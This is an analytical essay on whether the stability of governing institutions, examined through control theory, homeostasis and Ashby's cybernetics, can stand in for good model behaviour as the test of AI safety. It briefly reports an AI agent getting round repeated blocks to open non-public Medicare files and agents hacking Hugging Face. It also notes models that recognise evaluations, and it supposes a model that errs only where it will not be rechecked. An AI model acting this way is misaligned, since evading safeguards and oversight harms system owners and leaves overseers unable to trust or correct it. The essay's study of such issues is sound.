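# Systemic stability as a criterion for AI safety, and whether it can be told apart from good behaviour

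## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Much of its technical work concerns the models themselves, including whether a chatbot will help with a crime, whether it deceives its users, and how often it is wrong. Other work concerns the companies, regulators, auditors and monitoring tools that detect and respond to failures in AI systems. The most ambitious version of this work treats AI as safe when the institutions that govern it can absorb shocks and correct errors. This condition is called stability, a term from engineering and biology. Stability would replace good behaviour as the test of safety, but it is not obvious that anyone can tell the two apart.

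Two hypothetical insurance companies each let an AI model decide 10,000 claims a month. The first company's model gets one claim in a thousand wrong. Nobody reviews its decisions, and the company has no procedure for reopening a claim, so ten wrong decisions a month are never corrected. The second company's model gets one claim in fifty wrong, or 200 a month, but staff recheck its decisions, find 97 percent of the errors within a week and reverse them, which leaves six uncorrected. Which company has the safer AI?

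The second company ranks higher if one counts only the errors that stand, though 194 of its customers lived with a wrong answer for up to a week, which may be too long for someone waiting on an urgent operation. The ranking also depends on what goes wrong. If a redesigned claim form causes both models to get one claim in ten wrong, the first company produces 1,000 lasting errors a month without knowing it, while the second produces 30, provided its staff can cope with the extra work. If the forms stay the same but the staff go on strike, the second company has 200 lasting errors a month and the first still has ten.

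*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, notes that when a company discovers worrying behaviour in its AI, the resulting risk depends largely on the company's processes for detecting and responding to such problems. It adds that audits of these processes are uncommon.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* illustrates the opposite intuition with a metal rod in a car. The rod meets a safety standard, which is then abolished while the rod stays in place. The commenter expects most people to call the car exactly as safe as before, but also thinks it would be foolish to use such a rod without any standard. The two judgements are compatible because how safe a thing is differs from how good anyone's reasons are for relying on it. The first insurer may well own a safe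 model, but it has no way of finding out.

### The parts of a feedback loop

Model behaviour is what a particular AI model does across the inputs and situations it meets. The Singapore Consensus's glossary defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. The governing system is wider still and consists of the people, organisations, rules and tools involved in observing AI systems and correcting or restricting them. At the second insurer, it includes the staff who recheck claims, the manager who can withdraw the model and the rule that allows a claim to be reopened.

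Unlike the first insurer, the second has a feedback loop, an arrangement in which someone or something observes the result of an action and uses it to adjust the next one. The standard example is a thermostat, which Billman (2020) breaks into its components in *Homeostasis*, an essay on regulation in the body. The room's temperature is the variable, and a thermometer is the sensor that measures it. The thermostat itself is the decision-maker. It compares the reading with the set point, the target value towards which a regulator corrects, say 20 degrees. If the gap is large enough, it switches on the actuator, which is the heating or the cooling. The thermometer then measures the new temperature and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the deviation.

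At the second insurer, the recheck is the sensor, and the decision-maker is whoever compares the number of errors with the set point, the number the company will tolerate. The actuator is the power to reverse a decision or withdraw the model. All of these have to work. A company that logs every error but has no authority to undo one has a sensor but no actuator. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, which summarises a chapter of a control engineering textbook, calls a system closed loop when its parts influence one another in a cycle and open loop when something breaks the cycle. By this definition, the first insurer's system is open loop.

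Feedforward regulation acts before a disturbance has had its effect. In Billman's example, the furnace starts as soon as someone opens a window in winter, before the room has cooled. This requires a sensor on the window and some knowledge of what open windows do. Testing a model before release is a bit like this, since the developer acts on a forecast of trouble. The method fails for any disturbance that nobody thought to monitor, which is one reason to keep the thermometer too.

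A perturbation is a shock that moves a system away from its usual state, as when an open window in January cools a heated room. An equilibrium is a state in which a system stays if nothing disturbs it. FBSwiki describes stability as bounded disturbances giving bounded errors. In the 1890s, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov defined it exactly, as staying close to an equilibrium after starting close to it. A feedback loop does not guarantee stability. According to FBSwiki, feedback can pass the sensor's noise into the rest of the system, and it can itself cause instability. For example, a furnace that responds to an hour-old reading will overheat the room and then let it go cold.

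### Where the boundary runs

Every statement about a system's stability assumes a system boundary, the line between the system and its surroundings. Billman illustrates nested control with an airliner. The engines and wings form the lowest level, the autopilot regulates them, and the pilot takes over from the autopilot for take-off and landing. Air traffic controllers direct the pilot, and the Federal Aviation Administration sets the policy that the controllers follow. The question of whether the flight is safe has a different answer at each level. Billman also points out that the body's higher levels of control cannot work if its lowest components fail. The same applies to aircraft, since no policy can keep a plane in the air without engines.

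If the boundary is drawn around the model alone, the first insurer has the safer AI, since its model makes fewer errors. If it is drawn around the company, the second insurer does better in an ordinary month and far better after the change of forms. If it is drawn around the whole society, the comparison is unsettled again. An ombudsman might hear from the first insurer's customers and force it to reopen their claims, in which case a loop outside the company corrects its errors even though it has no loop of its own. The second insurer's customers might have borrowed money or gone untreated during the week before the correction, and the company's record of a mistake and its repair would leave out that harm.

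The boundary also determines what counts as a perturbation. If a supplier sends the second insurer a faulty model update, the insurer experiences it as an outside shock. For a regulator that oversees both the supplier and the insurer, the same update is an event inside the system, and the regulator should examine why the supplier was able to send it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so a loss at a lower level need not mean a loss at a higher one. The paper also distinguishes losing control of an AI from losing control of the things people care about, such as a reliable food supply. AI can disrupt the food supply without any AI gaining control of it. A society can therefore lose control of things it cares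 about while every individual model remains under control, and an assessment that covers only individual models will not detect this.

### Two claims that sound alike

People who say that safety belongs to the system may mean two things. The modest claim is that people working on safety should also act outside the model. The much stronger claim, the systemic criterion, is that we should judge AI safety by the stability of the governing system instead of by model behaviour.

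A small formula shows the distance between them. The number of lasting errors in a month is

N × e × m

where N is the number of decisions, e is the share that the model gets wrong, and m is the share of wrong decisions that nobody catches. For the first insurer this gives 10,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 10, and for the second 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 6. The formula supports the modest claim, because a company that cannot improve its model any further can still reduce m. It lends no support to the systemic criterion. Halving e does exactly as much good as halving m. To get from one claim to the other, an advocate has to add a premise, for instance that e will jump without warning whenever conditions change, so that only m is worth relying on.

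The modest claim has wide backing. In 2026 the Singapore Consensus made societal resilience (preparing society for failures and misuse) a separate pillar of its agenda, on the grounds that prevention alone had proved insufficient, and kept its pillar on building trustworthy systems. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and objects to blanket statements that exclude either.

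Papers that commit fully to the systemic criterion are harder to find. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) comes close when it calls for governance that addresses "regime stability rather than model-level intent alone", but the word "alone" leaves model-level intent some role. *Managing the Stochastic* (2025) goes further in one respect, because it treats a language model's output as inherently unsafe and makes safety a property of the workflow around the model. But that workflow is a software architecture with a deterministic layer of checks, and it includes no regulator or court. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does consider institutions, and argues that durable safety requires practical ways to correct, constrain or replace arrangements that stop working. But it also requires those arrangements to preserve "meaningful human agency". This is a requirement about what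 the system is for, and a system can be stable without meeting it.

So the two claims need separate evidence. A case in which better monitoring would have prevented an accident supports the modest claim. Supporting the systemic criterion also requires a reason to think that, once the governing system is stable, the model's behaviour makes no further difference to whether the AI is judged safe.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

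The terms are older than AI. In the nineteenth century, the French physiologist Claude Bernard argued that a constant internal environment allows an animal to live freely. His American successor Walter Cannon coined the term homeostasis for the processes that maintain it. Billman recounts that Cannon chose the Greek for "similar" over the Greek for "same" because he meant a condition that varies within limits. In 1943 Norbert Wiener, Julian Bigelow and Arturo Rosenblueth, who worked closely with Cannon, linked self-regulation in animals to the negative feedback used in engineering. Wiener later named the study of such regulation cybernetics. In *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, Bechtel and Bich argue that this engineering version overshadowed a broader idea.

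Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, extended the same principles to systems as large as a brain or a society, and his chapter on stability discusses equilibrium "in part and whole". In 1973, the ecologist C. S. Holling defined resilience as distinct from stability. A related tradition in safety engineering leads to Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in complex technology. *When Openness Fails* (2025) summarises system safety as the view that safety is an emergent property of the whole system, not of its individual components, and that constraints and working feedback maintain it.

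The dispute in AI took its current form in March 2024, when Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property*. Cullen replied that May. Some of the later argument is about what the word "safety" should cover. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering would exclude some projects that a broader conception of the field includes. Fearnley and Habli think the term has already stretched too far, from the hazards that safety science studies to systemic injustices and existential risks. Their objection applies to anyone who extends the boundary of safety to the whole society.

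Other writers looked at many models working together. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) proposes building rules, checks and evaluation into networks of interacting models. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that such networks can fail even if every model in them is aligned, meaning that it behaves as intended. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) argues that much technical research concentrates on model behaviour and neglects how authority passes to machines across a whole system.

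Some argue that we should judge a model's safety by the system that governs it, because harm depends on where people use the model and what happens after it makes an error. Others reply that a governing system can only correct errors it can detect and reverse, and that AI now does some of the detecting. According to the Singapore Consensus, frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally.

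### Definition, measurement and causation

Whether stability can be distinguished from good behaviour is a question about three things, which the insurers' formula helps to separate.

The question of definition is whether anyone can specify stability without referring to good behaviour. Since m is the share of *wrong* decisions that go uncaught, nobody can calculate it without a standard for right ones. Similarly, a thermostat can hold a room at 35 degrees as steadily as at 20, and nothing in its control loop determines which temperature suits the people inside.

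Measurement depends on what an observer can see. In a normal month the second insurer's staff catch 194 errors. Suppose that one month they catch 97. The model may have improved, so that it made only 100 errors and the staff missed three. Or the staff may have grown careless and caught 97 out of 200, leaving 103 wrong decisions uncorrected. The company's log would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the company needs another source of information, such as a second team that rechecks a random sample, or planted errors that show how many the staff find.

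The question of causation is whether e can change while m stays fixed, and vice versa. The formula treats them as independent. So did the calculation for the redesigned form, which assumed that staff who had been handling 200 errors a month could handle 1,000 equally well, though they might not. Staff who rarely see an error may also stop checking carefully, so a better model could make the check worse. The model can also affect m directly. If it could recognise which claims the staff were going to recheck, and made mistakes only on the others, m would rise with no change in the staff or the rules. The Singapore Consensus reports that some frontier systems have already shown that they can recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour to it.

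## Stability in control theory

Control theory is the branch of engineering that designs feedback loops and predicts how they will behave. In defining stability, it distinguishes staying close to an equilibrium from returning to it. After a small push, a marble in a frictionless bowl would roll back and forth forever but stay near the bottom, so the bottom is a Lyapunov stable equilibrium. With friction, the marble also comes to rest at the bottom again, which makes the equilibrium asymptotically stable. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl is at an unstable equilibrium, since the slightest push sends it down the side.

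In symbols, x(t) is the state of the system at time t and x* is the equilibrium. The equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x(0) − x*| < δ implies |x(t) − x*| < ε for all t ≥ 0.

Here ε is how far the system is allowed to stray from x*, and δ is how close to x* it must start to stay within that distance. A suitable δ must exist for every ε, however small. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if x(t) also converges to x* whenever the system starts close enough.

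Engineers can often prove stability without working out the system's path. They look for a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere around it, and never increases as the system moves. For the marble, this quantity is its energy. If the quantity always falls until the system reaches the equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. It is much harder to think of such a quantity for a regulator.

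An equilibrium can satisfy the definition and still be fragile, because δ may be tiny. A harder push can send the marble over the rim and out of the basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which it returns. The equilibrium may also be a bad place to stay. The definition covers only pushes to the marble, not changes to the shape of the bowl. The philosopher James Justus has argued that the definition suits ecosystems badly. It suits institutions even less, because they are less like a marble in a bowl than ecosystems are.

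The definition also works when x* changes over time. If x* is an airliner's planned course instead of a fixed point, stability means that a gust of wind causes only a small departure from the course. This version is more useful for AI, where models and rules change every few months.

### A property of the loop

The simplest loop has a quantity x that grows at rate a and a corrector that pushes it down in proportion to its size, with strength k. The rate of change of x is then

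ax − kx = (a − k)x

and x returns to zero only if k is greater than a. A corrector of strength 2 succeeds against a quantity that grows at rate 1 and fails against one that grows at rate 3. Nobody could tell which by inspecting the corrector, because it is the same in both loops.

Two parts that are each stable alone can also form an unstable loop. Suppose two automated sellers price similar goods, and let x and y be the amounts by which their prices exceed the normal level. Each seller gradually lowers its own price towards normal but raises it in response to the other's:

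rate of change of x = −x + 2y

rate of change of y = −y + 2x

If either x or y stays at zero, the other decays to zero. But if both start at 1, both initially rise at a rate of −1 + 2 = 1, and they rise faster as they grow. Testing either seller alone would not reveal this instability. A system can also be stable when one of its parts is unstable. A broom standing on its end falls over, but a person can keep it upright by moving the hand beneath it.

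This makes "a stable model" an odd phrase. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) note that control engineers define stability for systems that change over time and are described by explicit equations. Most AI systems have instead been fixed mappings from an input to an output, with no state that could return to an equilibrium. When some AI researchers call a model stable, they mean mainly that it performs just as well when the data change. Ullrich and colleagues want to redefine the engineering terms to cover all kinds of AI systems, which would be unnecessary if the old definitions already did. The insurers' claims models become part of a system that is stable or unstable in Lyapunov's sense only when their outputs affect what happens to them next.

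### Delay

Correction usually comes late. If the corrector acts on a measurement that is T days old, the loop becomes

rate of change of x(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − T)

The strength k still has to exceed a, or x keeps growing. But a strong correction based on an old measurement overshoots, like the furnace that responds to an hour-old reading, and x swings above and below zero. If k is too large, each swing is bigger than the last. A longer delay lowers the largest k that avoids this, until no k is both large enough to stop the growth and small enough to keep the swings from getting bigger. This happens when aT reaches 1, so proportional correction can stabilise x only if aT is below 1.

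For a quantity that doubles every D days, the growth rate a is ln 2 / D, so the condition is T < D / 0.693, or about 1.44 doubling times. If the amount of harm AI could do doubles every four months, or about 122 days, the delay has to be shorter than about 176 days. If it doubles every 89 days, the limit is about 128 days. Even when the delay is well below the limit, the corrector has little room for error. With a doubling time of 122 days and a delay of 84 days, any k between 1 and 2.7 times the growth rate keeps the system stable. With a delay of 150 days, k must be between 1 and about 1.26 times the growth rate, and a regulator would need luck to hit that range.

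These figures are illustrative and do not measure governance, because nobody has found a single quantity that represents the harm AI could do, and regulators do not respond in strict proportion to anything. The limit also applies only to a corrector that reacts to its last measurement. A corrector that uses that measurement to forecast the present can tolerate a longer delay if its forecasts are good. Still, the general point holds for many kinds of loop. Chin and colleagues include lagging measurements, too little time to react and badly timed interventions among the ways to lose control.

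### The Medicare breach

In 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took about 12 weeks to tell the Australian government that one of its AI agents had broken into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a site that publishes figures on Australia's national health insurance. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as visiting websites. OpenAI was testing this one internally and had asked it to research medical spending. On 18 June, the agent got round repeated blocks and opened non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. OpenAI told the government on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* puts the delay at 84 days, but it was already 19 June in Australia when the breach happened, so the local dates give 83.

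Emails and text messages released by the Australian government show how the time was spent. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) lists them chronologically, in Australian time.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI's security team had a record of it | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days |
| Record until OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
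| Email until the agency's staff read it | 10 to 11 September | about 36 hours |
| Reading until the agency confirmed the security flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. The email had gone to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which a minister conceded staff checked only once a day. Reading it at once would have saved a day and a half of the twelve-week delay. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew that anything had happened, when the feedback loop had no working sensor. The company found the breach in a review of billions of past test and training runs, which it began after its agents hacked into another technology firm, Hugging Face.

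OpenAI said it spent the next four weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and accepted that it is better to notify people early with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he promised immediate notification and more monitoring while new models are in training. Immediate notification would remove the 29 days, but only the monitoring could shorten the 54.

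Eighty-four days is below both limits in the worked example, but the comparison makes the institutions look faster than they are. The 84 days end with an email, whereas T ends when a correction takes effect. Services Australia could repair its own website within days of reading the message, but a correction that requires legislation takes far longer. The government plans an AI safety law for 2027, at least 197 days after the breach. However, the breach was a single event, and nothing about it doubled every few months. The case gives a realistic length for one part of T.

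### Calls to slow down

Shortening the delay or slowing the growth makes aT smaller. In 2026, proposals to slow the growth came from within the AI industry. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He says he changed his mind because AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, which speeds up progress, and because the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe.

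In terms of the worked example, his first reason is that *a* is rising, so a delay that is short enough today may become too long even if no institution slows down. An 84-day delay meets the condition only while the doubling time is longer than about 58 days.

In his essay, Amodei asks AI companies to admit outside evaluators with much the same access as employees. He also asks companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators would shorten T, since they could report an incident without waiting for the company. The limits would lower a.

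A second essay followed on 30 November. It proposes a law barring a powerful new model from helping to develop more advanced ones for an initial 60 to 90 days, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. In the Medicare case, a 14-day wait starting on the day of the breach would have ended almost six weeks before the date by which OpenAI had a record of it. A 60-day wait would have ended before the government heard of the breach, and a 90-day wait about a week afterwards. An agency could extend the wait under Amodei's proposal, but it would need to know of a reason to do so.

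The same essay contains an idea that is closer to a feedback loop. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a rule that would block the training or use of models above certain levels of capability until safety had improved to match. Development would resume when measurements showed enough improvement, whereas a fixed wait ends on a set date whatever anyone has learnt, unless somebody intervenes. However, Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds, so the rule has no set point.

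Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that the slowdown would be much too short. He writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI. He thinks that learning how to make superintelligent AI safe will take many years, and that the United States' lead over China is too small for it to slow down alone for that long. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If, for example, the correction that matters is a scientific discovery five years away, the formula requires a doubling time of about three and a half years or more, so four months is far too short and even two years is not enough. The disagreement between Lifland and Amodei is largely about which correction T should measure.

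Others doubt that the right people would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for profit is dangerous but asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's own company is winning the race. Governments have shown little enthusiasm for a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, recounts that President Trump rejected one, while the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. If only one company slows down, the race hardly changes.

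Slower growth alone does not guarantee stability, because the correction still has to be stronger than the growth even when aT is far below 1. Amodei accepts a version of this point. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and researchers would not have known how to use the time.

### When guarantees about the parts are enough

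The two sellers formed an unstable loop although each was stable alone. The small-gain theorem, which the engineer George Zames published in 1966, gives a condition that rules this out. The gain of a subsystem is the largest factor by which it can magnify a disturbance. If two stable subsystems with gains g₁ and g₂ feed into each other, the loop is stable whenever

g₁ × g₂ < 1

After one trip round the loop, a disturbance of size d has a size of at most g₁g₂d, after two trips at most (g₁g₂)²d, and so on. If g₁g₂ is below 1, these amounts add up to at most d / (1 − g₁g₂). The sellers each have a gain of 2, so the product is 4 and the theorem doesn't guarantee stability. If each had a gain of 0.5, the product would be 0.25, and testing each seller separately would be enough to show that the pair is stable.

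Suppose the second insurer retrains its claims model every month on the decisions its staff have let stand. The staff miss 3 percent of the model's errors, so 100 extra wrong decisions put three into the training data, a gain of 0.03. If each error in the data makes the retrained model decide ten more claims wrongly, that is a gain of 10. The product of the two gains is 0.3, so the 100 extra errors lead to 30 the next month and nine the month after, and the total never exceeds 143. If a busy period causes the staff to miss 15 percent, the product rises to 1.5. The 100 errors then lead to 150 the next month and 225 the month after, even though the staff still catch most errors and the model is no more sensitive to bad data than before.

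So guarantees about parts can add up to a guarantee about the whole, but only if someone has measured the gains and knows every connection between the parts. The insurer's case also shows that the calculation needs facts about the model's behaviour, because the gain of 10 describes how the model responds to errors in its training data. Information about the staff cannot replace those facts.

A loop can fail the theorem's test and still be stable. If one of the sellers lowered its price whenever the other raised its own, with the same strength of 2, the product of the gains would still be 4, but both prices would return to normal. Negative feedback often works this way, and many good control systems have gains far too large to pass the test.

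### Public trust and controversy

*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) applies this kind of mathematics to governance. Its model links public trust in the AI systems that governments use with the intensity of controversy about those systems. In each period, a person's trust depends on their basic disposition and the trust of the people around them, and it falls as they perceive more controversy. The intensity of controversy depends on a constant baseline, past levels of trust, and past controversies, whose influence fades.

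The model can contain any number of people, but one is enough to show how it works. Let u be the amount by which this person's trust differs from its equilibrium, and v the same for controversy. With numbers chosen for illustration, the next period's values are

next u = 0.5u − 0.3v

next v = 0.2u + (0.6 + b)v

The 0.5 is the share of a change in trust that persists, and the −0.3 is the damage that controversy does to trust. The 0.6 is the share of past controversy that remains in memory, and b is how strongly controversies trigger more controversies. The Jacobian, the matrix that turns one period's deviations into the next period's, has rows (0.5, −0.3) and (0.2, 0.6 + b).

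Whether a deviation fades depends on the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its characteristic patterns. Here they solve

λ² − (1.1 + b)λ + 0.5(0.6 + b) + 0.06 = 0

The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among these eigenvalues. If it is below 1, every deviation eventually dies out, and Lai and colleagues use this as their criterion of stability. The spectral radius is about 0.68 for b = 0.2 and about 1.04 for b = 0.55. It reaches 1 at b = 0.52. The table shows what happens after a sudden controversy of size 1.

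| Period | Trust, b = 0.2 | Controversy, b = 0.2 | Trust, b = 0.55 | Controversy, b = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.80 | −0.30 | 1.15 |
| 2 | −0.39 | 0.58 | −0.50 | 1.26 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 0.13 | −0.79 | 1.50 |
| 10 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −1.02 | 1.84 |

After one period, trust has fallen by the same amount in both cases, so an opinion poll taken then could not show which public will recover.

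Because the model is linear, the size of a shock does not affect whether the deviations fade or grow. A controversy ten times as large produces deviations ten times as large, but only a change in the coefficients can move the system across the boundary. The model therefore has no equivalent of the marble going over the rim. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that real trust probably has tipping points.

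Surprisingly, the 0.2 in the matrix is positive, so more trust leads to more controversy. The paper justifies this by saying that people notice failures more, and react more strongly, when they expect a system to work well. It calls this a modelling choice, not an empirical finding. If distrust increased controversy instead, the 0.2 would become −0.2, and in the one-person version the boundary would drop from b = 0.52 to b = 0.28. A society with b = 0.4 would recover under only one of the two assumptions.

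In the paper's simulations, trust has far less influence. With five people and a memory of 0.5, the boundary lies at a self-triggering strength of about 0.50, almost exactly where memory and self-triggering add up to 1. Making the effect of trust on controversy ten times as strong moves the boundary by less than 0.001. The simulated systems become unstable because controversy triggers more controversy, and they would become unstable at nearly the same point if trust had no effect on controversy.

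The analysis assumes that the network of influence between people, the baseline rate of controversy and all the coefficients stay fixed. When Lai and colleagues instead let the baseline rise with trust, the system becomes very slightly more stable. They have not yet fitted the model to data, so nobody knows the spectral radius for any country or agency. They say the model must be fitted before anyone uses it for prediction.

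Even a well-fitted version of the model would describe only part of a governing system. It tracks what people perceive and includes no auditor, product recall or measure of harm. Trust may recover because an agency repaired a fault or because the people harmed by it gave up complaining, and the paper states explicitly that its criterion cannot distinguish between these cases.

The way the model represents AI failures matters most for the systemic criterion. If the systems in use cause more scandals on their own, the baseline rises, but the baseline does not appear in the Jacobian. In the one-person version with b = 0.2 and a basic disposition of 1.5 on the paper's trust scale of 0 to 2, a baseline of 0.1 gives an equilibrium trust of 0.86. A baseline five times as high lowers it to 0.56 and leaves the spectral radius at 0.68. Stability does not depend on how often AI systems fail, but only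 because the model assumes that failures affect the baseline alone. If frequent failures also made journalists and the public quicker to connect one scandal with the next, b would rise too, and worse behaviour would push the system towards the stability boundary.

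## Homeostasis and resilience

Control theory can show that a system returns to its equilibrium without showing that the equilibrium is desirable. Physiologists instead start with the conditions a body needs to live and ask what maintains them.

Cannon's examples of homeostasis in *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932) include body temperature and blood sugar, which vary only within limits although the outside world keeps disturbing them. In a passage quoted in Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952), Cannon argues that because the body consists of unstable material and is continually disturbed, its constancy is itself evidence that something is working to maintain it. This inference depends on the disturbances, so if an AI company has gone a year without a serious incident, its safeguards may be good, or nothing may have happened to test them.

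Cannon ended the book by asking whether societies have anything similar. He compared roads, canals and railways to the bloodstream because they carry goods to the people who need them, but he found only crude signs of automatic regulation. Anyone who judges AI safety by the stability of institutions takes up his question, and first has to say which conditions should stay constant.

### Essential variables

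Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the quantities that must stay within limits for an animal to survive. A man is fine if his hair goes from four inches long to one inch, but he will soon die if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 to 30. Biologists can find the essential variables by disturbing one quantity after another and seeing which changes the animal recovers from and which turn it into something very different, for example by killing it. The variables also depend on one another. Once a rat's heart stops, its breathing stops too, and its body cools to room temperature.

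Ashby calls behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. Blood sugar, for instance, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 percent. When it falls below about 0.07, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose, and the animal gets hungry. When it rises too far, the pancreas releases more insulin, the muscles and skin take up glucose, and above 0.18 percent the kidneys pass glucose into the urine. So the body has several ways to correct one variable, and on the low side they start before it reaches its limit.

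A healthy animal is therefore a stable system, but it meets a stricter requirement than Lyapunov's definition. A dead rat at room temperature is also at a stable equilibrium, because it cools down again if warmed. For a living rat, the limits are the points beyond which it dies. A society has no such clear limits, so people have to choose them, and the choice may be a value judgement. Ashby raised a version of this difficulty when he asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes. He answered that his theory mainly concerns simpler creatures.

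### Stability belongs to the combination

A gas thermostat for a water bath works through six links. The temperature changes the size of a capsule, the capsule moves a lever, the lever turns a tap, the tap changes the flow of gas, the gas changes the flame, and the flame changes the temperature of the capsule. Ashby writes that "the stability belongs only to the combination" of these links. He points out that an engineer can settle five of them and still not know whether the thermostat is stable, because that depends on how the sixth relates to the rest.

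If someone installs the lever backwards, the thermostat heats a bath that is already too hot. If they also install the tap backwards, the two mistakes cancel out and the thermostat works. Whether one link is right therefore depends on the other links, and an inspector who corrected only the tap would break the thermostat again.

Ashby adds that holding one variable of a stable system constant can make the rest unstable. Suppose x is the number of AI incidents a regulator faces above the normal level, and y is the number of its investigators above the normal level:

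rate of change of x = x − 2y

rate of change of y = 2x − 2y

Incidents (x) lead to more incidents, investigators (y) reduce them, and the regulator hires more investigators when incidents rise. After a shock, both numbers swing back and forth and settle at zero. If the regulator freezes hiring, y stays at zero and the rate of change of x equals x, so incidents grow without limit while the number of investigators stays constant. Homeostasis keeps some variables constant by letting others change a great deal, so a governing system in which nothing ever changes is probably not homeostatic.

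As with the two automated sellers, separate tests of the parts would miss all this. But the parts still matter, because a company that replaces its model changes a link, and the governing system may then lose its stability even though the staff and the rules have not changed.

### The homeostat

Ashby built the homeostat to show that a workable combination can arise without a designer who knows which connections are right. The machine had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and the magnets' deviations from their central positions represented the essential variables. Each unit sent out an electric current proportional to its magnet's deviation. This current passed through coils in the other three units and turned their magnets, which changed their currents. Every connection had one setting for its direction and another for its strength. With some settings, all the magnets swung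 back to the centre after a push, but with others, each movement made the next one larger.

An ordinary feedback system has fixed settings, but the homeostat could change its own through rotary switches. Each of its four units had a switch with 25 positions, which gives 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, and Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers. When a unit's magnet turned about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and that unit's switch stepped from one position to the next until the magnet came back. Ashby called such a system ultrastable, meaning that it changes its own wiring until its variables return within limits.

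In one experiment, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and reversed the direction of the connection, so that the magnet swung away from its central position. The first new position of the switch happened to bring it back. He reversed the connection again, and this time three positions failed before the fourth worked. Later he joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The system became unstable and stepped through its settings until it reached some that were stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again.

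The experiment with the fibre is relevant to the claim that institutions will adapt to AI, because a system that adapts to a constraint may come to depend on it. If regulators settle on methods that work while only a few companies can train powerful models, those methods may fail once many companies can.

Ultrastability protects against wiring errors. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it responds to a small roll by rolling the plane further, and never stops doing so. An ultrastable autopilot would respond the same way only until the roll grew large enough to change the connections.

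But the homeostat searches at random. If half the settings work, it needs two tries on average, and if one in a thousand works, it needs a thousand. The magnet is out of position throughout the search, which is harmless, but a hospital that tried a thousand procedures for supervising an AI system would injure patients with most of them. The search must also begin well before the system reaches a state that would destroy it. An ultrastable pilot that started to change its connections only when the wing touched the ground would be useless. Ashby says that stabilising mechanisms in general promote survival without guaranteeing it. Institutions that learn from failures have the same weakness, because a failure may destroy them before they can learn from it.

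### Requisite variety

Even a regulator with the right connections may have too few responses. With his law of requisite variety, Ashby showed how this limits what the regulator can achieve.

Suppose a regulator faces 12 kinds of disturbance and has three possible responses. Assume also that the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes. With 12 disturbances and only three responses, the regulator must use at least one response for four or more disturbances, and those four lead to four different outcomes. So however well the regulator chooses, at least

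12 / 3 = 4

kinds of outcome remain. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction: log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 2 bits, which is the variety of four outcomes. To reduce the outcomes to one kind, the regulator would need 12 responses. Under the same assumption, each response can turn at most one disturbance into the outcome that the regulator wants, so at least nine of the 12 disturbances will end in some other way.

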